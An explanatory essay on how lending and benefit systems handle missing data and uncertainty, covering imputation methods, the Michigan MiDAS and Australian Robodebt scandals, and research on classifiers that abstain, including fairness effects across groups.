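Blattner and Nelson estimate that equal precision would remove about half of the disparities in approval and misallocation. For approvals, this holds only for minority applicants. Low-income applicants gain less than one point, and the share of their refusals that are mistaken rises. Better information distinguishes safe people from risky ones who had all looked average, which helps the first group and exposes the second. They also advise more caution about their low-income estimates, because the bank exams only weakly shifted lending to that group.

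The lender in the study also has more information than most real lenders, because it knows how noisy each group's score is. A bank cannot lawfully look up an applicant's race to judge how noisy her score is, although it can see how much credit history is in her file. The study is still a working paper. *Reducing Racial Disparities in Consumer Credit*, an article in *Management Science*, cites a 2024 version.

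### Should a lender charge extra for uncertainty?

For a single loan with the payoffs above, a lender does not need extra compensation for knowing little about an applicant, contrary to many people's intuition. Expected profit falls in a straight line as p rises, so it depends only on the mean of p. Suppose one applicant has a known 8 percent chance of default, and another is equally likely to be a 2 percent risk or a 14 percent risk. The expected profit on the first is 20. On the second it is 80 or −40 with equal chance, which also averages 20.

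A lender that dislikes variable results might still want compensation for uncertainty. Aigner and Cain considered a similar employer, who subtracts a "risk discount" from the expected productivity of people whose test scores are unreliable. They gave three reasons to doubt that the discount would be large: big firms can pool their risks, the firms that mind uncertainty least will compete for the people other firms discount, and a large discount would reward anyone who devised a better test.

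Pooling works especially well in lending. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans to people like the second applicant, each of whom is independently a 2 percent or a 14 percent risk. It expects 80 defaults, and the actual number will be within 9 of that about two times in three. Not knowing which borrowers are which adds nothing to this spread, which would be the same if the lender knew that every borrower was an 8 percent risk.

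Making more loans does not bring a lender's result closer to the average if the lender is wrong about the whole group at once. If all 1,000 borrowers are 2 percent risks, the lender will make about 80,000, and if all of them are 14 percent risks, it will lose about 40,000. When the two cases are equally likely, the average is 20,000, but the lender will not end up near it. In *Measuring Portfolio Credit Risk Correctly*, Tarashev (2009) studied an investor with this kind of shared uncertainty about default rates and about how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. Under realistic assumptions, the uncertainty substantially raised the risk of extreme losses. In simulations for *The Effects of Estimation Error on Measures of Portfolio Credit Risk*, losses that a lender judged to have a 0.3 percent probability could actually have a 1 percent probability.

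Uncertainty about a group's default rate is a good reason for a lender to limit how much it lends to that group, or to hold more money in reserve, but a poor reason to refuse every member. If the lender makes 50 such loans instead of 1,000, it loses about 2,000 in the bad case, and it learns the group's default rate from those loans. Lenders can also misjudge the default rate of well-documented borrowers, as many did before 2008.

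A second reply is adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract the people who know it is a good deal for them. If one lender starts approving applicants with no credit score, its first applicants may be people whom other lenders rejected after a closer look. The worry is reasonable, and it grows when applicants know more about their own risk than the lender does. But adverse selection changes only the average default rate. If the people who take up the offer default at 15 percent rather than 12, the lender should use 15 percent as its estimate for them.

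Charging applicants more because their risk is uncertain can raise the average risk among those who still borrow. Suppose half the applicants without a credit score have a 4 percent risk of default and half have a 20 percent risk, so the average is 12 percent. Safer applicants are more likely to have a cheaper alternative. If the higher price drives away half of them and none of the others, the average risk among those who remain rises to 14.7 percent.

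The third reply is that capital rules make uncertainty costly for some banks, even if their shareholders don't mind it. Under the international Basel standards, banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must add a margin for likely errors to their estimates of default, and the margin must be larger when the data are poorer. The rule doesn't apply to lenders that are not banks, and it makes little difference to banks on the simpler standardised approach, where an ordinary consumer loan usually carries the same capital charge whoever the borrower is.

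The cost is also limited. Suppose the lender in the example had to hold an extra 40 of capital per loan because of the margin. If its shareholders wanted a 10 percent return on that capital, each loan would cost 4 more, and the break-even rate would fall from 10 percent to 9.6. The lender would then refuse an applicant with an estimate of 9.8 percent but still lend to one at 4.8 percent.

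## How models fill gaps, and two benefit systems that got it wrong

Someone has to choose how a lender's software handles empty fields before the lender can compare an applicant's risk with its break-even rate. In the example below, that choice alone raises one applicant's estimated risk of default from 5 percent to 21 percent.

### One blank income box, five methods

A loan applicant has an ordinary credit record, but his income field is empty because his employer didn't answer when the lender called. The lender has 1,000 past loans to people who match him in every other field. For simplicity, suppose income takes only three values.

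| Income on file | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| 40,000 | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| 60,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Blank | 100 | 21 | 21% |

The simplest method is to drop every incomplete record. The model then learns from the 900 complete loans and can't make a prediction for our applicant. Dropping records also makes the lender underestimate its default rate, which was 7 percent for the complete loans but 8.4 percent for all 1,000.

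A second method fills the blank with the mean. The average recorded income is 40,000, and people who earn that much default at 5 percent, so the applicant is assigned a 5 percent risk. This understates the risk even if missing incomes follow the same distribution as recorded ones, because risk falls steeply between 20,000 and 40,000 and much less after that. If the lender also writes 40,000 into the 100 blanks in its training data, that group grows to 400 loans with 36 defaults, and the estimated risk for people who really earn 40,000 rises from 5 to 9 percent. The method also gives low earners a reason to leave out their income, since someone who earns 20,000 is assigned a 15 percent risk if he reports it and a much lower one if he doesn't.

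Multiple imputation fills the blank several times instead of once. Each time, the software draws a plausible income based on data on similar people and makes a prediction. Here a third of the draws would be 20,000, a third 40,000 and a third 60,000, giving predictions of 15, 5 and 1 percent, which average 7 percent. Because these predictions fall on both sides of the 10 percent break-even rate from the earlier example, the lender can see that the missing income might change its decision. A single inserted value would hide this. But the 7 percent is right only if incomes are missing at random, and in this lender's data people with blanks default at three times that rate.

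A fourth method adds a missing indicator, an extra field that is 1 when income is blank and 0 otherwise. The model can then give the blank its own weight. With nothing else to distinguish borrowers whose income is blank, the model's best estimate for our applicant is that group's rate, 21 percent.

The last method is built into XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below 30,000, and boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. During training, XGBoost tries sending all the blanks down each branch of a question and keeps the direction that fits the outcomes better. If the 100 blanks join the people below 30,000, that branch has 66 defaults in 400 loans, or 16.5 percent. If they join the people above, that branch has 39 in 700, or 5.6 percent. Grouping them with the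 low earners fits better, because the blanks' 21 percent default rate is closer to the low earners' 15 percent than to the 3 percent of everyone else. Our applicant therefore goes down the low earners' branch and gets 16.5 percent from this one question, although XGBoost never estimated his income.

| Method | Estimated risk | Decision at a 10% break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete records | none | none |
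| Insert the mean | 5% | approve |
| Multiple imputation | 7% | approve |
| Default branch (one question) | 16.5% | refuse |
| Missing indicator | 21% | refuse |

### What a model learns from past blanks

The indicator is the most accurate of these methods for people with blanks as a group, provided future blanks arise for the same reasons as past ones. So it matters why those 100 borrowers had blanks. Low income can't be the whole explanation, because they defaulted more often than people who earn 20,000.

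Suppose 80 of the 100 borrowers came through a broker who rushed the forms and earned a commission on every loan, and 20 of those 80 defaulted. The other 20 borrowers had employers who didn't answer the phone, and one of them defaulted. The model is in effect using blank fields to identify the broker's loans. Twenty loans are far too small a sample to rely on, but their 5 percent default rate is a better starting point for our applicant than 21 percent. If the lender stops using the broker, his past loans will still raise the model's risk estimates for applicants with blank fields, even though they never dealt with him.

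The problem can be worse when models are trained on staff decisions rather than on what borrowers did. Suppose loan officers phoned about a missing income only when they liked the rest of the application. Most of the remaining blanks would then belong to people the officers were going to refuse anyway. A model trained on those decisions would learn to treat a blank as a reason for refusal, when the officers had left it unfilled because they already planned to refuse.

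Even a well-founded weight becomes outdated when incomes go missing for a new reason. For example, the lender might start getting incomes from a payroll company, and the connection might fail for a weekend. Every applicant that weekend would have a blank income, but as a group they would default at the ordinary 8.4 percent. Each applicant's estimated risk would still be 21 percent with the missingness indicator and 16.5 percent with the default branch. The lender would refuse them all and forgo an average profit of 16 per loan, using the earlier payoffs of 100 for a repaid loan and −900 for a default. Testing on old loans would not have revealed the problem, because their incomes were missing for the old reasons.

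The model can also make the opposite error. If most blanks in the training data came from outages like this one, the model learns to treat blanks as harmless, and people with low incomes who notice this can leave their income blank. If the training data had no blanks, XGBoost still sets a default branch for them at every question, but without any evidence for which branch it should be.

A lender can reduce these problems by recording why a value is missing, with separate codes for "employer did not reply", "applicant declined to say" and "connection failed". It should also track how often each field is blank. If that rate jumps, it should stop using the model's answers for cases where the field is blank.

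### When people are missing from the training data

Blanks are often more common in some groups than in others. If 5 percent of one group's applications leave income blank and 20 percent of another's do, a model that refuses all such applications refuses four times as large a share of the second group for that reason alone. A common remedy is to train the model under a fairness constraint, such as equal approval rates, but this can fail when the training data leave people out.

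In 2020, Goel and colleagues, whose causal diagrams showed what a lender can recover from its past loans, also studied data that is missing whole people, such as refused applicants, rather than single fields. They proved that if past decisions determined who is in the data, the usual estimates of a model's error and approval rates for each group will be wrong, however many records there are. A model can therefore treat two groups equally among the people a lender once approved but very differently among everyone who applies.

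They tested existing fairness methods on two public datasets with training records missing. Adult contains census records, used to predict who has a high income, and COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, used to predict reoffending. One method is designed to give both groups the same share of favourable predictions. The gap between the groups rose from 2.3 percentage points in the training data to 26.5 in the test data on COMPAS, and from 3.9 to 11.4 on Adult. Another method is meant to equalise false negatives, the cases where the model wrongly predicts "no". Between the training and test data, its gap rose from 0.6 points to 9.9 on COMPAS and from 0.3 to 3.8 on Adult.

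These results mean that a lender cannot take a fairness figure from its training data as proof of how it will treat new applicants. They don't show which way of filling an empty field is fairest, because the experiment removed whole records.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In the loan example, the weight given to a blank came from data, but in Michigan officials wrote it into the rules. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. Among other tasks, MiDAS searched for signs that people had claimed unemployment benefits they were not entitled to.

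The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked in its December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS used "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency supplied, rather than a learned model. When an employer's wage report didn't match a person's claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days, or 14 for people who used paper mail, the rules required a finding that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency.

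Answering did not always help, because some of the multiple-choice options also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that she had not intentionally given false information. Fraud requires intent, which the software could not determine.

The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS billed her for the overpaid benefits, a penalty of two to four times that amount, and interest. If she didn't pay, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

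Many claimants may not have known about the questionnaire. The agency posted it to an online account that people had little reason to open once their benefits had ended. The agency's new form also left out the older form's warning about what would happen if people didn't reply.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the system posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She said she never saw the questionnaire, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Because she hadn't replied, the agency found a year later that she had committed fraud, and charged her $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire went to an address she had left. She later conceded she had misreported her wages, but said it was a mistake. The state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and pay.

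Other people did send information, but the system failed to find it. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a *Detroit Free Press* article republished by Government Technology, describes agency records and judges' decisions on appeals that the newspaper's reporters obtained. The records suggest that some data never made it from the old mainframe into MiDAS and that some became corrupted on the way. Less than two months before MiDAS started, Robert Kester correctly told the agency that he had quit his job. The agency accused him of fraud anyway, and its own representative conceded at the hearing that he had committed none.

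MiDAS could also miss new documents. Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a separate system for scanned documents that MiDAS couldn't read. In cases like his, the "missing" data was already in the agency's files. Agency officials would neither confirm nor deny an import problem, so nobody outside the agency knows how many cases it affected.

MiDAS also filled gaps with the mean. According to the court, the consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to spread earnings evenly when an employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off in February. The agency divided that by the quarter's 13 weeks and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he had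 no job.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The agency turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the practice had broken federal rules.

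### What the published error rates refer to

The 93 percent error rate often quoted for MiDAS covers only some of the cases it flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases. The state had reviewed 22,427 of them, all decided by the computer alone, and found no fraud in 20,965.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. In May 2017, it reported an interim reversal rate of 47.5 percent for these cases in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It published final figures for both groups that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

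| Cases | Reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, interim | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Some staff involvement, final | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups, final | 62,784 | 70% |

If the 40,195 computer-only findings in the final review include all the cases from 2016, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the rest, which explains the drop in the reversal rate from 93 to 85 percent. The final review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case, and left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93 percent rate to more than 60,000 fraud determinations, but the reversal rate for all of them was 70 percent.

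A reversed fraud finding does not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. That account may be generous, since the agency was describing its own mistakes. Still, the figures measure false accusations of fraud, not false claims of overpayment.

In the interim review, 72 percent of the reversals in that group involved findings based on wages averaged over a whole quarter, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer could supply weekly wages. Some of the claimants may have worked while on benefits, but the averaged wages could not prove it.

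Repayment came slowly. To settle an earlier federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings, and in August 2017 the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action took almost nine years, and Bridge Michigan reported that a judge gave final approval in January 2024 to a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people. The group was small partly because the state's supreme court had limited the case to people who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015, as the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains.

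Claims against individual officials failed in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), where the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held two supervisors immune. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such procedures were unlawful. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. Michigan has since cut the maximum penalty from 400 to 100 percent of the overpayment and barred fraud findings based only on a mismatch detected by a computer.

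### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, as it was popularly known, was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight (two weeks). The government had employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year, which did not show when in that period the person earned the money.

According to barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog, the scheme filled the gap by dividing the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights under review. If the result for a fortnight was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system treated the person as overpaid and raised a debt.

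Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, lets people earn $100 without any reduction, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar above that. These rules are invented to keep the sums simple. A student earns $1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, $15,600 in total, and receives no benefit. She then loses the job, correctly reports no earnings, and receives the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She owes nothing. But the system averages her $15,600 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $600 each, calculates that she should have received $250 less in every fortnight she claimed, and bills her $3,250.

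The average gives the right total for the year but the wrong income for every fortnight. Multiple imputation would have exposed the problem, because many different patterns of work add up to $15,600. She would owe the full $6,500 if she had earned all of it while on benefits, and nothing if she had earned none of it then. With a range that wide, the annual total is enough reason to ask her for payslips but not to bill her.

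Uneven earnings were common among the people the scheme targeted. Averaging in effect assumed that people had stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for those without standard full-time hours, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023 that the scheme gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government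 kept it going for almost three more years. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it decided to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

Once the system had raised a debt, the recipient had to disprove it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says this often meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. If recipients had lost these records, both the government's missing fortnightly income figures and their own missing documents counted against them.

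The robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme had cost the government more than $2.4 billion by June 2026. About 125,000 people are due compensation, and in September 2026 parliament passed a bill to exempt those payments from income tests, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

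### How the two systems differed

Both systems replaced unknown earnings with an average, treated the result as fact, and left people to prove it wrong. Neither used machine learning, so a more accurate model would not have corrected the rules. Before sending any bills, the agencies could have tested the averages against the records of people whose weekly or fortnightly pay they already knew.

Michigan's MiDAS inferred more from missing data than Robodebt did. Robodebt turned missing pay figures into a debt, which payslips could at least confirm or refute. MiDAS could turn a missing reply into a finding about the person's intent, even though an empty reply field contains no information about intent. With the penalty added, the person could then owe up to five times the original debt.

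The two governments also corrected their mistakes differently. Australia cancelled the averaged debts as a group, because the method was faulty in every case. Michigan reviewed its findings one at a time and upheld about 30 percent of them. Reviewing them individually may have preserved some correct fraud findings, but it took until August 2017, two years after the agency stopped making automatic decisions.

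The real figures were harder to get in Michigan, where the agency said employers often would not supply weekly wages. The Australian department had the legal power to demand payslips and bank records, but left recipients to find them.

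## When a model should decline to predict

MiDAS and Robodebt both produced answers even when the agency had no usable figures. A model can instead abstain when a mistake is too likely. Its operator has to decide what chance of a mistake is too high and whether the model's estimate of that chance is reliable.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may leave some cases unanswered. Suppose a wrong answer costs 5, abstaining costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. If the chance of a wrong answer is e, answering costs 5e on average, so abstaining is cheaper when 5e is more than 1. In general, a model should abstain when

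chance of error > cost of abstaining / cost of an error

Here the limit is 1/5, so the model should abstain whenever it is less than 80 percent confident. If there are only two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so a model should never abstain when abstaining is more than half as bad as an error.

With the earlier payoffs, a lender loses 900 by lending to someone who defaults and forgoes 100 by refusing someone who would repay. If an applicant's chance of default is p, the expected cost of mistakes is 900p for approving and 100 × (1 − p) for refusing. If abstaining costs 45, it is the cheapest choice when both of those costs are above 45, which happens when p is between 5 and 55 percent.

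The 45 has to cover everything that follows, including any mistakes a human reviewer makes. It may leave out burdens on other people. For example, a two-week wait can matter a great deal to an applicant but cost the lender almost nothing.

Chow's rule does not depend on why an error is likely. It gives the same decision for the applicant with one month of bank statements, whose estimated risk was 10.4 percent, as for a member of a group that has defaulted at a rate of 10.4 percent over thousands of loans.

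### Acceptance rate and selective risk

When a model can abstain, its acceptance rate is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example below, a model makes 1,000 predictions: 400 at 99 percent confidence, 300 at 90 percent, 200 at 75 percent and 100 at 55 percent. Its confidence is accurate, so 50 of the 200 predictions at 75 percent are wrong. The last column assigns a penalty of 5 to each error and 1 to each abstention.

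| Lowest confidence answered | Acceptance rate | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 129 | 12.9% | 645 |
| 75% | 90% | 84 | 9.3% | 520 |
| 90% | 70% | 34 | 4.9% | 470 |
| 99% | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 620 |

Selective risk, the error rate on the cases a model answers, keeps falling as the model answers fewer cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, where coverage is the share of cases answered. But the total loss from errors and abstentions is lowest at Chow's threshold and rises if the model abstains more than that. A vendor who advertises a 1 percent error rate should therefore also have to say how many cases the model left unanswered.

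An operator who can't quantify the harm of errors can set a target for either the error rate among answered cases (the selective risk) or the share of cases answered, then optimise the other. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) examines the version that sets a maximum selective risk and answers as many cases as possible. The operator can instead require answers for, say, 80 percent of cases and minimise errors among them. In practice, this means ranking past cases by the model's confidence and setting the threshold so that 80 percent lie above it.

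### Why a model can be sure about a case it has never seen

All of this depends on accurate confidence figures, which are least reliable for cases outside the range of the training data. In a hypothetical lending model, every extra 10,000 of income doubles the odds of repayment. The training data contain incomes from 20,000 to 60,000, and people who earn 40,000 repay with odds of 19 to 1. A shopkeeper mistakenly enters his shop's annual turnover, 140,000, as his income. The model doubles the odds ten times, to about 19,500 to 1, which gives him a repayment probability above 99.99 percent. He passes any threshold the lender is likely to set, even though the training data contain no incomes near 140,000.

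The model's confidence depends on how far a case lies from the line between "repay" and "default", not on how close it is to past cases, so the model can be more confident about a case that is far from all of them. Other kinds of model fail differently. A decision tree would put the shopkeeper in the same branch as people who earn 60,000 and assign his prediction the same confidence as theirs, which may be just as unjustified.

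Researchers have several ways to catch such cases, or to correct for fields that are missing. Each needs its own assumptions.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, distinguish "ambiguity rejection", which is abstaining where mistakes are likely, from "novelty rejection", which is abstaining on cases very unlike the training data. A simple form of novelty rejection works like this:

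1. Choose a measure of distance between cases, such as how much they differ across all fields.
2. Take some ordinary cases that the model did not train on, and measure how far each one is from its nearest neighbours in the training data.
3. Set a limit that 99 percent of these distances fall below.
4. Abstain on any new case beyond the limit.

This would catch the shopkeeper. It would also flag about 1 percent of ordinary applicants, and some people who are unusual but plainly safe.

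The method works only if unfamiliar people have unusual values in the recorded fields. The 45-year-old immigrant who repaid loans abroad for twenty years has a US file much like a young borrower's. The training data contain many such files, so a distance check would not flag hers.

The software needs a number in every field to calculate how far an applicant is from the training data. If it fills each blank with the mean, an applicant who left most of the form empty ends up near the middle of the data, and so looks more typical than almost anyone else. The operator can avoid this by also counting how many training cases have the same fields missing and abstaining if there are too few.

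### Disagreement among resampled models

Another approach is to train many models on slightly different data and abstain when they disagree. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, drew 101 random samples from a training set, each time allowing the same record to appear more than once, and trained a model on each sample. For each person, they then calculated the chance that two of these models would give the same answer. If a of the models predict "yes" and b predict "no", that chance is

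1 − 2ab / (101 × 100)

The agreement score is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. Cooper and colleagues abstained when the score was below 0.75, so they made a prediction only when at least 87 of the 101 models agreed. When they used random forests (collections of decision trees) on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, almost half the people fell below the threshold. For nearly a quarter, the models were split about evenly, so any one model's prediction was close to a coin toss.

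They also tried a version that abstains less, called "super" ensembling. Each of the 101 voters is the majority vote of a set of models, which cancels some of the noise before the votes are compared. The table gives results for Taiwan Credit, a dataset of credit-card customers used to predict default. Each cell shows women first, then men.

| Model | Abstention rate | Abstention rate, "super" | Error rate, one model answering everyone | Error rate on answered cases | Error rate on answered cases, "super" |
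|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 56.7% / 59.9% | 6.7% / 8.0% | 26.8% / 29.1% | 9.6% / 11.2% | 15.3% / 17.8% |
| Random forests | 24.0% / 28.1% | 3.9% / 4.7% | 20.5% / 23.3% | 12.0% / 13.9% | 15.8% / 18.3% |
| Logistic regression | 2.1% / 2.5% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 17.8% / 20.9% | 17.0% / 20.1% | 17.5% / 20.7% |

The abstention rate ranges from under 1 percent to almost 60 percent, even though the customers are the same in every row. It depends far more on the type of model than on who the customers are. Small changes in the training data change decision trees a lot but hardly affect logistic regression, which fits one weight per field. Cooper and colleagues warn that models can agree perfectly and still be wrong. The logistic regression models agreed about nearly everyone, but they were wrong about 17 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men for whom they made a prediction.

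The method assumes that the training data include the relevant kinds of people, but too few of them. Resampling cannot add people who are missing from the data, so if a lender has always refused applicants without a credit record, none of the 101 samples will include their outcomes. The models may give different predictions for such an applicant, or they may all give the same unjustified one.

### Conformal prediction with missing values

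Conformal prediction gives, instead of a single figure, a range wide enough to contain the true value a chosen share of the time, say 90 percent. The operator trains a model on some past cases and tests it on others, known as the calibration set. If 90 percent of the errors in that set are smaller than 100, the range for a new case is the prediction plus or minus 100, with a small correction for the size of the set. The method works with any model, provided the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases.

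However, the 90 percent is an average over everyone, and the rate can be lower for people with gaps in their data. Suppose a lender predicts how much an applicant can afford to repay each month. Its errors are mostly below 80 when income is on file, but they often reach 250 when it isn't. An applicant without a recorded income gets a prediction of 450, and the loan requires 300 a month. With the average margin of 100, the range is 350 to 550 and the loan looks affordable. With a margin of 250, which fits applicants whose income is missing, the range is 200 to 700 and the loan may not be affordable. A lender that abstains whenever the range includes the required payment would abstain only if it used the wider margin.

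Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, found a way to get the right margin without needing many past cases with exactly the same gaps:

1. Train the model as usual, filling any blanks.
2. Note which fields are missing for the new person.
3. Delete the same fields from the calibration cases, even though their values are known.
4. Fill the blanks, make predictions for these cases and measure the errors.
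5. Use those errors to set the width of the new person's range.

One version uses only calibration cases that had no other missing fields. This gives ranges of accurate width but can leave few cases. A second version keeps every case, but its ranges are often wider than necessary. It also assumes that outcomes vary more when fewer fields are known.

In simulated data with ten fields and a fifth of the values missing, a standard conformal method fell short of the 90 percent target for the worst combination of missing fields, even with a large training set. Both new versions met the target. Zaffran and colleagues also predicted blood platelet levels for 28,855 trauma patients, and their method brought the results for each common combination of missing fields closer to 90 percent. They present this partly as a matter of equity, because a patient whose test result is missing through bad luck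 should not get a range that is less likely to be right.

Their proof mainly assumes that values are missing through "bad luck", or completely at random. Deleting the income field from people who reported it shows how the model performs without income, but not how people who chose to leave the box blank differ from everyone else. Credit histories are an even harder case. A lender could delete its past borrowers' histories and calibrate on what remains, but these people would still have borrowed before, unlike the 24-year-old who never has.

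Later work has tried to relax the assumption. The proof in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) still requires it, but the methods also worked in simulations where values were missing for other reasons. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, report a guarantee for every kind of missingness, which they achieve by weighting calibration cases differently. Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, point out that this approach depends on how well the weights are estimated. They instead guarantee that, among all people missing a given field, such as income, the range will contain the truth at least 90 percent of the time, regardless of why the field is missing. For every combination of missing fields they can promise only approximate results, and 20 fields have more than a million combinations.

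Even these guarantees hold only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. The guarantees no longer apply if a payroll connection fails for a weekend, or if the lender has outcomes only for people it approved.

### How abstaining can widen gaps between groups

Abstaining usually makes a model's answers more accurate on average, but it can make them less accurate for some groups. In this invented example, a model abstains whenever it is unsure.

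| | Large group (900 people) | Small group (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 600 | 20 |
| Unsure and right | 200 | 25 |
| Unsure and wrong | 80 | 25 |
| Sure and wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Accuracy when it answers everyone | 89% | 45% |
| Accuracy when it abstains if unsure | 97% | 40% |

Abstaining raises overall accuracy from 84.5 to 92.5 percent, so an operator who looks only at the total will see an improvement. But in the small group, the model makes many of its mistakes with high confidence, so abstaining leaves those in place and removes more than half of the correct answers.

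In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data. They used five datasets of photos, text and chest X-rays in which a model can learn a shortcut that works in most cases. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It is then likely to miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

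In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. In MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group. When the model answered half the questions instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

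Jones and colleagues also proved that, for a common family of symmetric, roughly bell-shaped distributions of confidence, abstaining raises a model's accuracy for a group if the model is right about more than half of that group when it answers everyone, and lowers it if the model is right about less than half.

None of their datasets involved lending, and the effect doesn't always appear. In the Taiwan Credit results above, abstaining reduced the gap between men's and women's error rates from 2.3 to 1.6 points for decision trees and from 2.8 to 1.9 for random forests. But credit data contain shortcuts, such as account age, that could make a model confidently wrong about recent immigrants.

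As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to do as well as possible for whichever group had the worst results before letting them abstain. This method, called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), made accuracy much more equal across groups, and abstaining then improved it for all of them. The method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and lenders often don't have that information.

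### Two proposals for fairer abstention

Lenders and colleagues add a fairness check to the decision to abstain. Their system, IFAC, first looks for broad patterns, such as a model that predicts low incomes for Black women in their thirties who work in management but not for other people of that age in the same job. If a person fits such a pattern, the system finds the 10 most similar people in a reference group, here white men, and the 10 most similar people outside it. It marks the prediction as unfair if the share with good outcomes is more than 30 points higher in the reference group. What happens next also depends on the model's confidence:

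| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the fairness check | keep the prediction | abstain |
| Fails the fairness check | abstain | reverse the prediction |

In a test on US census data, a random forest had to answer about 80 percent of cases. Ordinary abstention raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 percent, and IFAC raised it to 80. But ordinary abstention lowered the false-negative rate, the share of people with high incomes for whom the model predicts low ones, only for white men. The rate rose for other groups, leaving a gap of 40 points between white men and Black women. IFAC reduced the largest gap to 20 points. On court records from Wisconsin, IFAC improved fairness less but was as accurate as ordinary abstention.

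The reviewer also sees the comparison behind each "unfair" mark. In one example from Lenders and colleagues, many of the similar white men had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might reasonably keep the low prediction. In another they didn't, so the reviewer might reverse it. Lenders and colleagues have not yet tested whether real reviewers use the comparisons this way. The system also needs to know each person's race and sex when it makes a decision, which would be a serious obstacle in US lending. When a prediction fails both tests, the software reverses it without human review.

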